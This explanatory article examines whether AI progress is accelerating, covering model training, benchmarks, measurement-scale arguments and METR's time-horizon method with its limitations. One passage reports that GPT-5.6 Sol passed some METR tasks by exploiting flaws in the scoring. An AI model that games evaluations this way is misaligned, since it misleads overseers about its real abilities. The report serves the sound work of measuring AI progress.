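# Whether AI progress is accelerating, and how competition drives it

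## How AI systems are built and how their progress is described

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth in what AI systems can do, such as answering questions, writing software or carrying out a job that takes a person several hours. Since 2012, most of it has come from a method called deep learning. The systems that now draw the most money and attention are language models, programs that take in and produce text. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the strongest models and compete for the lead. In 2026, researchers, company heads and politicians argued about whether progress had sped up and whether this competition was responsible.

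### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers ("weights") that converts an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers train it on examples rather than writing its rules by hand. Each time its output misses the target, a training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by more than 100 independent experts, describes an image network whose first layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces.

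In the first stage, pretraining, the developer splits a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, into short pieces called tokens, and trains the network to predict each token from the ones before it. Given "The capital of France is", an untrained network rates every continuation as about equally likely; after enough examples, it rates "Paris" far above the rest. Good predictions depend on grammar, facts and some arithmetic, so the network learns these too. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the resources for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result, called a base model, continues text fluently but is not yet a dependable assistant.

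The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises them, and training changes the weights to make well-scored answers more likely. Sometimes the scores come from people's preferences, which is how a base model learns to act like a helpful assistant. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do the scoring by checking whether an answer matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests.

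Automatic scoring is easy to repeat many times, and this has made progress uneven. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one example from the summary, staff at METR, a research group that tests AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI ability and found none of the results useful. A measure built only from tasks that a computer can check will therefore tend to capture the areas where AI is improving faster.

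Developers can also use more computation when the model answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until it drowns. A system without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then interpreted each line to fit that answer. A reasoning system listed three candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. Reasoning at length costs more per answer. Since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from this extra computation, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data.

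An AI agent is a model run in a loop by ordinary software, which gives it tools such as a web browser, a file system and a memory. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or the agent fails.

### Compute, efficiency and the frontier

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Researchers also use "compute" to mean the chips themselves. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining compute is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

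Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. If a better training method a year later reaches the same exam score with 4 × 10²³ operations, a third of the original amount, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by efficiency, so tripling efficiency and doubling the operations raises it sixfold. Whoever runs the chips can count the operations, but efficiency has to be inferred from comparisons between models. Outsiders often lack the details to do this because the companies with the most capable models disclose little about how they made them.

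The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given date, released or not. In July 2025, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, at the level of a human gold medallist. Anyone who looked only at the products on sale that month would have underestimated the frontier.

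Even among released models, which one leads can depend on how much computation each gets. The blogger thezvi reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that in late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used index at its maximum setting, but one setting lower the top models tied at 62.

Weaker developers can follow the frontier cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Some researchers have obtained highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it spreads capability without directly advancing the frontier.

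### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of bugs in real software that a model must fix. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, fixed about 76% of them, compared with about 73% for GPT-5. The survey also rescales scores so that 100% equals human performance. On that scale, the best result on the same benchmark rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Both sets of figures are correct, but they use different scales, so mixing them would misrepresent the trend.

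A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Leading models now answer more than 90% of the questions in MMLU, a test of academic subjects from chemistry to law. Scores that level off near 100% are not evidence of a slowdown, because they have almost no room to rise. Researchers then write harder tests. They designed Humanity's Last Exam to favour human experts over machines, but frontier models gained 30 percentage points on it in one year. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's own table, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reproduces.

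Scores can also overstate a model's ability. If the test questions were in its training data, the score measures memory, a problem researchers call contamination. Ability in one field is also a poor guide to ability in another. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad, while the best model in Stanford HAI's survey read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

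### Level, pace and acceleration

The level, pace and acceleration of AI progress are easy to confuse. The level is how capable the best model is at a given date. The pace is how much the level rises per unit of time, and acceleration is an increase in the pace. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Year | Level (score) | Pace (points gained since the year before) | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
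| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | – |
| 3 | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 130 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 145 | 15 | +5 |
| 6 | 165 | 20 | +5 |
| 7 | 180 | 15 | −5 |

The score sets a record every year, but progress accelerates only in years 5 and 6, after a steady pace up to year 4. In year 7 progress slows, even though the score is the highest yet and the gain is still larger than in year 2. A record score therefore does not show whether AI is accelerating. Determining that requires at least three measurements of the score, because acceleration is a comparison between two gains.

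Many quantities in AI grow by multiplication, which makes them hard to read on an ordinary graph. Suppose the longest task a model can complete takes a person 1 hour, and this length doubles every year to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 hours. The yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, so the curve gets steeper. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiplication, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 8 to 16, and the yearly points form a straight line.

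If the length starts at *L*₀ and has a doubling time of *d* years, then after *t* years it is *L* = *L*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ *L* = log₂ *L*₀ + *t*/*d*, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/*d*. A shorter doubling time means a steeper line, and a line that bends upwards means that the doubling time is shrinking. What counts as acceleration therefore depends on the scale, because with a fixed doubling time the length grows by more hours each year but by the same number of doublings.

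### The course of events since 2012

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won a leading photo-labelling contest by a wide margin, and researchers across the field turned to deep learning. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could attempt a new task, such as translation, after seeing a few examples in its input. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought language models to the general public by letting people use a successor to GPT-3 through a chat window. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

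In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 on 20 January 2025. R1's training method generates a group of answers to each problem and checks them against fixed rules, so it needs neither labelled examples nor a second model to judge the answers. R1's performance relative to costlier systems unsettled investors, and large American technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value.

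Agents improved quickly during 2025. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, their accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. In 2026 agents took on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in the company's own research work, the share of tasks agents completed alone rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are a developer's estimates about its own product, and even in October agents completed fewer than half of the tasks in either group alone.

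AI companies released new models throughout the year. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* dates GPT-5.5 to April, GPT-5.6 to July and GPT-6 to early September. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November.

### Who builds the models and who measures them

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). In China, Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek are among the leaders. On Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of competing models, Anthropic led in March 2026 with 1,503 points and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, borrowed from chess, a 22-point gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, lists the year's releases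 up to 18 November as 14 models from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. These totals are hard to interpret because they include small, cheap models that did not advance the frontier.

Much of the independent data on AI's growth comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation with 21 full-time staff at the end of 2025. It keeps databases of models and chips, and tracks data centre construction through satellite images and permits. A single benchmark stops distinguishing between the best models once they all score near the maximum, so in October 2025 it introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines at least four benchmark scores per model into one number. Epoch AI gets some of its money from companies whose products it measures, including commissions from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it publishes its funders and conflicts of interest (Epoch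 AI, 2026).

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It is best known for the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR also examines companies from the inside. In 2026, four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying that the researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models.

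Such access has drawbacks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its own findings relied on the removed material. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they cannot test the conclusions for themselves. Critics in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also doubt that a group that depends on a company's cooperation can act as a check on it.

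The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, unlike a non-profit funded by grants and commissions. It develops Inspect, open-source software for testing AI models, which METR adopted for its own measurements (METR, 2026). The institute also houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank.

The measurements from these bodies and the companies bear on three questions. Is AI progress speeding up or continuing at a high but steady pace? Are the developers and their governments in a race in which finishing first is worth so much that each side gains by taking more risk to move faster? And does either the acceleration or the race cause the other?

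## What it means to say that progress is accelerating

Whether progress has accelerated depends on the scale used to measure it. If a model's score rises by 10 points one year and by 20 the next, the pace has doubled only if each point represents the same amount of improvement. Statisticians call a scale with equal steps an interval scale. Celsius is one, because going from 10° to 20° is as much warming as going from 20° to 30°. Probably no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, so two people can accept the same data and still disagree about whether progress has sped up.

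### The same data in minutes and in doublings

METR's 50% time horizons are a good test case. Its January 2026 table gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5.

| From one release to the next | Months | Minutes gained | Minutes per month | Doublings gained | Doublings per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025) | 23.4 | 56.5 | 2.4 | 4.10 | 0.18 |
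| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 5.4 | 154 | 28.6 | 1.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 3.6 | 106 | 29.6 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

Measured in minutes, the pace rose about twelvefold and then held steady. Measured in doublings, it roughly doubled and then fell to slightly below where it began. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and METR has since lowered the figure for Opus 4.5 to 293 minutes. The columns differ because one treats equal additions to task length as equal progress, while the other treats equal multiplications that way. Data from more models would make both columns more precise, but no measurement of task length can settle which definition of progress to use.

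### Lewis's argument that capability has no such scale

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the problem extends to every available measure of AI. His argument can be set out in three premises.

Measuring how fast AI capability is growing, or whether its growth is speeding up, requires a scale on which equal steps are equal gains in capability.

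A test provides a scale for measuring whether AI progress is accelerating only if its scores correspond almost exactly to the ability it tests, and that ability corresponds almost exactly to capability in general.

Premise 3: No existing measure of AI has both links.

Existing measures can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, so they cannot show whether progress is accelerating.

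The first premise follows from what acceleration means. The second rests on the difference between ranking ability and measuring it. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, and a loose link between test scores and ability is enough to support that. But it would be absurd to say the first is 50% better. Sprinting is an exception, since someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Football is more typical, because running speed has exact units but footballing ability does not rise in proportion to it.

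Most of the dispute is over the third premise, which Lewis defends one measure at a time. The value of a percentage point on a benchmark depends on the job. An autopilot is useless until it is almost perfect, so the last fraction of a percent matters most, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs on even a few of its attempts would already be transformative. Lizka Vaintrob's earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of about 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points there could mean that a model had become better at mathematics generally, or that it had learned one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

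Chess-style (Elo) ratings have equal steps, because a lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance of winning at any level. But the steps measure the odds of beating an opponent, and most useful work is not a contest. Errors in predicting text also have exact units. Lewis compares these errors to human reaction times, which are loosely related to intelligence, though nobody thinks a person who reacts twice as fast is twice as clever.

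The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a curve chosen in advance to convert benchmark percentages into ability. In Lewis's illustration, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that a clipped straight line fitted the data just as well. Lewis accepts that swapping curves would leave the broad trend much the same. The paper also rated the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many users had felt that the earlier gap was larger. It attributed this mismatch to the many models released in between and the limited data on older ones. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps result from the modelling assumptions, so they need not match anyone's impression.

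Time horizons have a true zero and a natural unit, but it seems implausible that capability is proportional to them. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs for a task multiplies as tasks get steadily harder, not because AI ability itself grows exponentially. If so, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to true ability, and progress is roughly a straight line.

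The Opus example is persuasive because readers can tell that one gap in capability is bigger than another. Lewis accepts this and draws a comparison with democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Capability therefore has somewhat more structure than a bare ranking, which is enough to rule out absurd scales such as the ECI raised to the 250th power. But these judgements are too rough to show whether progress is accelerating, because the claimed accelerations are mostly changes of about a factor of two.

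### Three replies

One reply is that several different measures show acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of a faster pace in three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. If each scale had its own arbitrary distortion, the three would be unlikely to speed up at about the same time. But the distortions may have a common source. Test designers began writing more reasoning problems around when companies began releasing reasoning models. If the newer tests separate models more finely, steady progress will look faster on all of them. Vaintrob notes more generally that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might amount to 3 independent pieces of evidence. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at unusual coding problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.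 It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it is weak evidence against a change of pace. Lewis calls his own explanation far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit the same data.

A related defence, made in a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, is that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to be linear than the logarithm of the time horizon, because the ECI draws on more varied data. Varied data do make a ranking more trustworthy, but this argument assumes that progress is linear, which the index is supposed to help determine.

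Another reply ties the scale to inputs. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the effective-compute gap between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up the older model's compute to match the newer one, using the algorithms of the older model's day and about three months of adaptation. This is a ratio scale, so a tenfold gap means the same thing at every level. But it measures how much compute a gain would have required under the old methods, so a model with ten times the effective compute need not be ten times as capable. Researchers also have to choose between counting tenfold increases and counting operations, which is the same kind of choice as the one between doublings and minutes.

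The remaining reply is to measure consequences. Lewis himself considers economic measures the least bad, because they are closest to what people care about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam finds from OpenAI's data on its own research work that the tasks AI completes there lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. Measuring real work still leaves the problem of scale. OpenAI estimates that since March, the success rate of agents working alone on its research tasks has risen by 23 percentage points on two-to-four-hour tasks and 22 points on four-to-eight-hour tasks. These gains are almost equal in percentage points, but the first rate doubled and the second nearly tripled.

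Revenue has a clear unit, but it reflects sales as well as capability. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026. Some of that growth came from taking market share, so Todd would test whether Anthropic can keep growing at close to its longer-term rate of tenfold a year once it earns most of the industry's revenue. Adoption can also lag behind capability or suddenly catch up with it. Lewis thinks coding agents changed how programmers work without any visible departure from the time-horizon trend.

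### What a sudden break can show

This problem has a partial solution. If a trend's slope changes abruptly at one moment, but its value doesn't jump, the ratio of the slope just after that moment to the slope just before is the same on every scale that is a smooth, increasing transformation of the original.

To see why, let *x*(*t*) be the score at time *t*, and let the break come at score *x*₀, with slope *p* just before it and *q* just after. Let *y* = *f*(*x*) be the same score on another scale, where *f* is smooth and its slope *f*′ is always positive. By the chain rule, the slopes on the new scale are *f*′(*x*₀) × *p* and *f*′(*x*₀) × *q*. The factor *f*′(*x*₀), which is how much the new scale stretches the old one at that score, is the same on both sides of the break, so dividing the second slope by the first cancels it and leaves *q*/*p*.

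Gradual curvature depends on the scale used to measure progress. If *x* is progress on the original scale and *y* = *f*(*x*) is progress on a new one, differentiating twice with respect to time gives *y*″ = *f*″(*x*) × (*x*′)² + *f*′(*x*) × *x*″. Even if progress on the original scale is steady, so that *x*″ = 0, the first term remains, and its sign depends only on the choice of *f*. A suitable scale can turn any smoothly rising trend into a straight line, but no smooth rescaling can straighten a sudden break.

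Suppose a horizon doubles every 7 months until it reaches 10 minutes, and every 3.5 months after that. At the break, its slope becomes twice as steep, whether measured in doublings or in minutes. Over wider windows, the two measures diverge. The horizon gains 2.3 times as many minutes in the month after the break as in the month before, and 20 times as many in the 14 months after as in the 14 months before. In doublings, the ratio is 2 for both windows.

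Researchers have to use wide windows with real data because there are few frontier models and each score contains error. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports Anthropic's estimates from the AECI, its internal version of the ECI, around the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The pace rose by a factor of 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. METR's later estimate for Anthropic, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR adds that Anthropic made about two years of historical progress in one. That statement covers a whole year after the break, so it assumes that the AECI's steps are equal, which a ratio at the break would not require.

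The result also fails if the level jumps at the break, because the slopes before and after it are then measured at different parts of the scale. If a horizon jumps from 10 to 20 minutes and keeps the same doubling time, its slope is unchanged in doublings but twice as steep in minutes. The best fit in Epoch AI's analysis had both a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as steep.

The apparent acceleration could also come from a break in the measurement scale. METR's test suite joins a set of very short software tasks to a set of longer ones, and Lewis observes that the trend steepens at about the point where models move from one set to the other. If the longer tasks separate models more finely, *f* is not smooth there, and steady progress would produce a bend in the data.

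Within these limits, slope ratios give a fairer way to compare measures. If two measures are smooth functions of the same underlying ability, their slopes should change by the same ratio at the same break, even if neither measures ability in equal steps. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is about 2.1, within the range Epoch AI found across its measures. This match is more informative than finding that both measures rise, though a shared change in the tests could also produce it.

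### Four claims that go by the same name

People who say that AI is accelerating may mean any of four things. The yearly gains in this table are invented.

| Claim | Gains in years 1 to 4 | What a smooth change of scale leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| A high, steady pace | 20, 20, 20, 20 | The direction of progress, but not its evenness |
| A one-time step up | 10, 20, 10, 10 | The existence of a jump, but not its size or the return to the old pace |
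| A single change to a faster steady pace | 10, 20, 20, 20 | The break and its slope ratio, but not the evenness on either side |
| A pace that keeps rising | 10, 20, 30, 40 | The direction of progress, but not the upward curve |

Fast progress at a steady pace is not acceleration. A one-time jump, a single lasting increase in pace, and a pace that keeps rising look identical after two years but imply very different futures. After a jump, forecasters should shift the old trend line up and keep its slope. After a single increase in pace, they should use the new slope. If the pace keeps rising, any straight line will underestimate future progress.

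Analysts often have too little data to choose between these. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that goes to infinity at a finite date. Several upward-bending curves fit nearly as well as the best one, so the analysis could not determine a growth rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for acceleration by looking for a single break, but Epoch AI's summary of the paper notes that real accelerations may be more continuous. A faster pace may also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and has less room to expand.

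Whether progress appears to be accelerating can also depend on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors), the blogger Zvi writes that Anthropic's public models alone could support a one-time step at Mythos with no change of pace after it, but that adding the unreleased models METR saw makes that reading untenable. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the measured speed-up is a recovery from a slow period, and forecasters who take it as a sign that the pace will keep rising will overestimate future progress.

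## The length of task that AI can complete

Much of the case for acceleration rests on METR's chart of time horizons, which many people misread. METR (2026) explains in a January note on the method's limitations that a horizon is the amount of continuous work by one person that a model can replace, not how long the model can work on its own. A model with a two-hour horizon might need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

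### From timed tasks to a single number

To measure the length of tasks, METR timed people with relevant expertise on tasks in software, machine learning and related fields (Kwa, West et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). The original suite had 170 tasks, and the version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. If nobody completed a task, or METR never asked anyone to try, a researcher estimates its length.

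Each model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and every attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results to relate the model's success rate to task length. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling choices, uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task of length *t*. Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each model. The first, *h*, is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which *p* is one half. The second, β, sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The curve is a falling S-shape when plotted against the logarithm of task length.

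Some tasks are near-copies of each other, so METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of sixteen tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve to each sample.

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the formula gives (27/289)^β = 1/4, and β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds of success by 2^0.585, or about 1.5. For a 16-hour (960-minute) task, (960/289)^0.585 ≈ 2.02, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 2.02), or about 33%.

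That prediction depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler rule, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. The success rate would then halve with each additional 289 minutes, giving 10% on the 16-hour task instead of 33%. The 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. The two rules agree at the 50% point but diverge elsewhere, so a horizon is a poor guide to how a model will do on much longer or shorter tasks.

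### The trend and its doubling time

METR's January 2026 table compares the two suites. All horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Release | Original suite | Expanded suite | Confidence interval, expanded suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
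| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Kwa and colleagues found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have sped up in 2024. The January table gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The first figure includes the fast recent years, so the speed-up from the earlier pace is larger than the difference between these figures. Later estimates are closer to four months. In May 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon.

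Some of the speed-up came from the change of task suite. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had also made the trend line steeper. Its fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizon for weak models and raise it for strong ones. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from about 14 and a half hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month of progress at the 89-day rate, so the mistake was too small to have produced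 the speed-up.

The use of human time as the scale is a more serious worry. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, found that the logarithm of human time predicts well how hard a task is for AI, except for a marked kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Frontier models crossed that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, around the time the trend steepened. A kink confined to that range could explain a burst of apparent progress in 2024 but not the pace since then, because o1's horizon was already about 40 minutes. The horizon rose from there to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. But if tasks above 30 minutes get harder for AI more slowly than their length suggests, the faster pace could still come from the scale.

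### Why the measure reached its ceiling

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. By early 2026, it was running out of hard tasks. The expanded suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had human times for just 5 of them, and no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and its upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task. METR lists the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least 16 hours" and considers measurements above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

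Near the ceiling, small choices change the estimated horizon. METR tested this on Opus 4.6 by altering the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, which extends it further into the long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

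Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Training on the published tasks could explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not done this. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning optimisation problems, a type that Opus 4.6 also does well on elsewhere. METR concludes that a few tasks can have a large effect on a model's horizon.

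Errors in the human times also matter. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. METR's rough correction for this would lower the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

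Cheating by models has made time horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model attempts a long task eight times, passes twice honestly, passes four times by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and fails twice. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators drop those attempts. Because there are so few long tasks, a few such cases can change the horizon substantially.

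### The update of November 2026

METR responded with harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports new results for public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended work.

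The horizon kept growing on tasks with checkable answers. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the frontier horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier data. The horizon grew from 214 minutes with GPT-5 in August 2025 to a 40-hour week when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, which is about 3.5 doublings in 13 months, or one every 3.7 months. This comparison is rough because it combines results from different task suites, and the length of a week-long task is more often estimated than recorded.

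A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days in the January table and almost the same as the 109 days on the original suite. The pace since 2024 is clearly faster than the earlier doubling every seven months, but these figures show no sign of further acceleration and look more like a single change to a faster, steady pace.

Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that they failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the failures.

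The full title of METR's update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A program can score a coding task thousands of times, but only an expert can judge whether a new evaluation is useful, and experts are slow and may disagree. Adding longer tasks to the suite therefore raises the limit of what it can measure, but doesn't show how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work. Judgement is also hard to place on the same scale, because a task that no model completes gives only an upper limit on ability and no rate of improvement.

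### Criticisms and replies

Some criticisms concern how little data the chart is based on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its score, even by accident, by training on similar problems. In a reply under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (HCAST is the source of most of METR's tasks), one of the METR paper's authors accepts that time horizons use data inefficiently. METR wanted a measure people could interpret, and built about the smallest number of tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

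Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects estimates of AI time horizons much more than it affects the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

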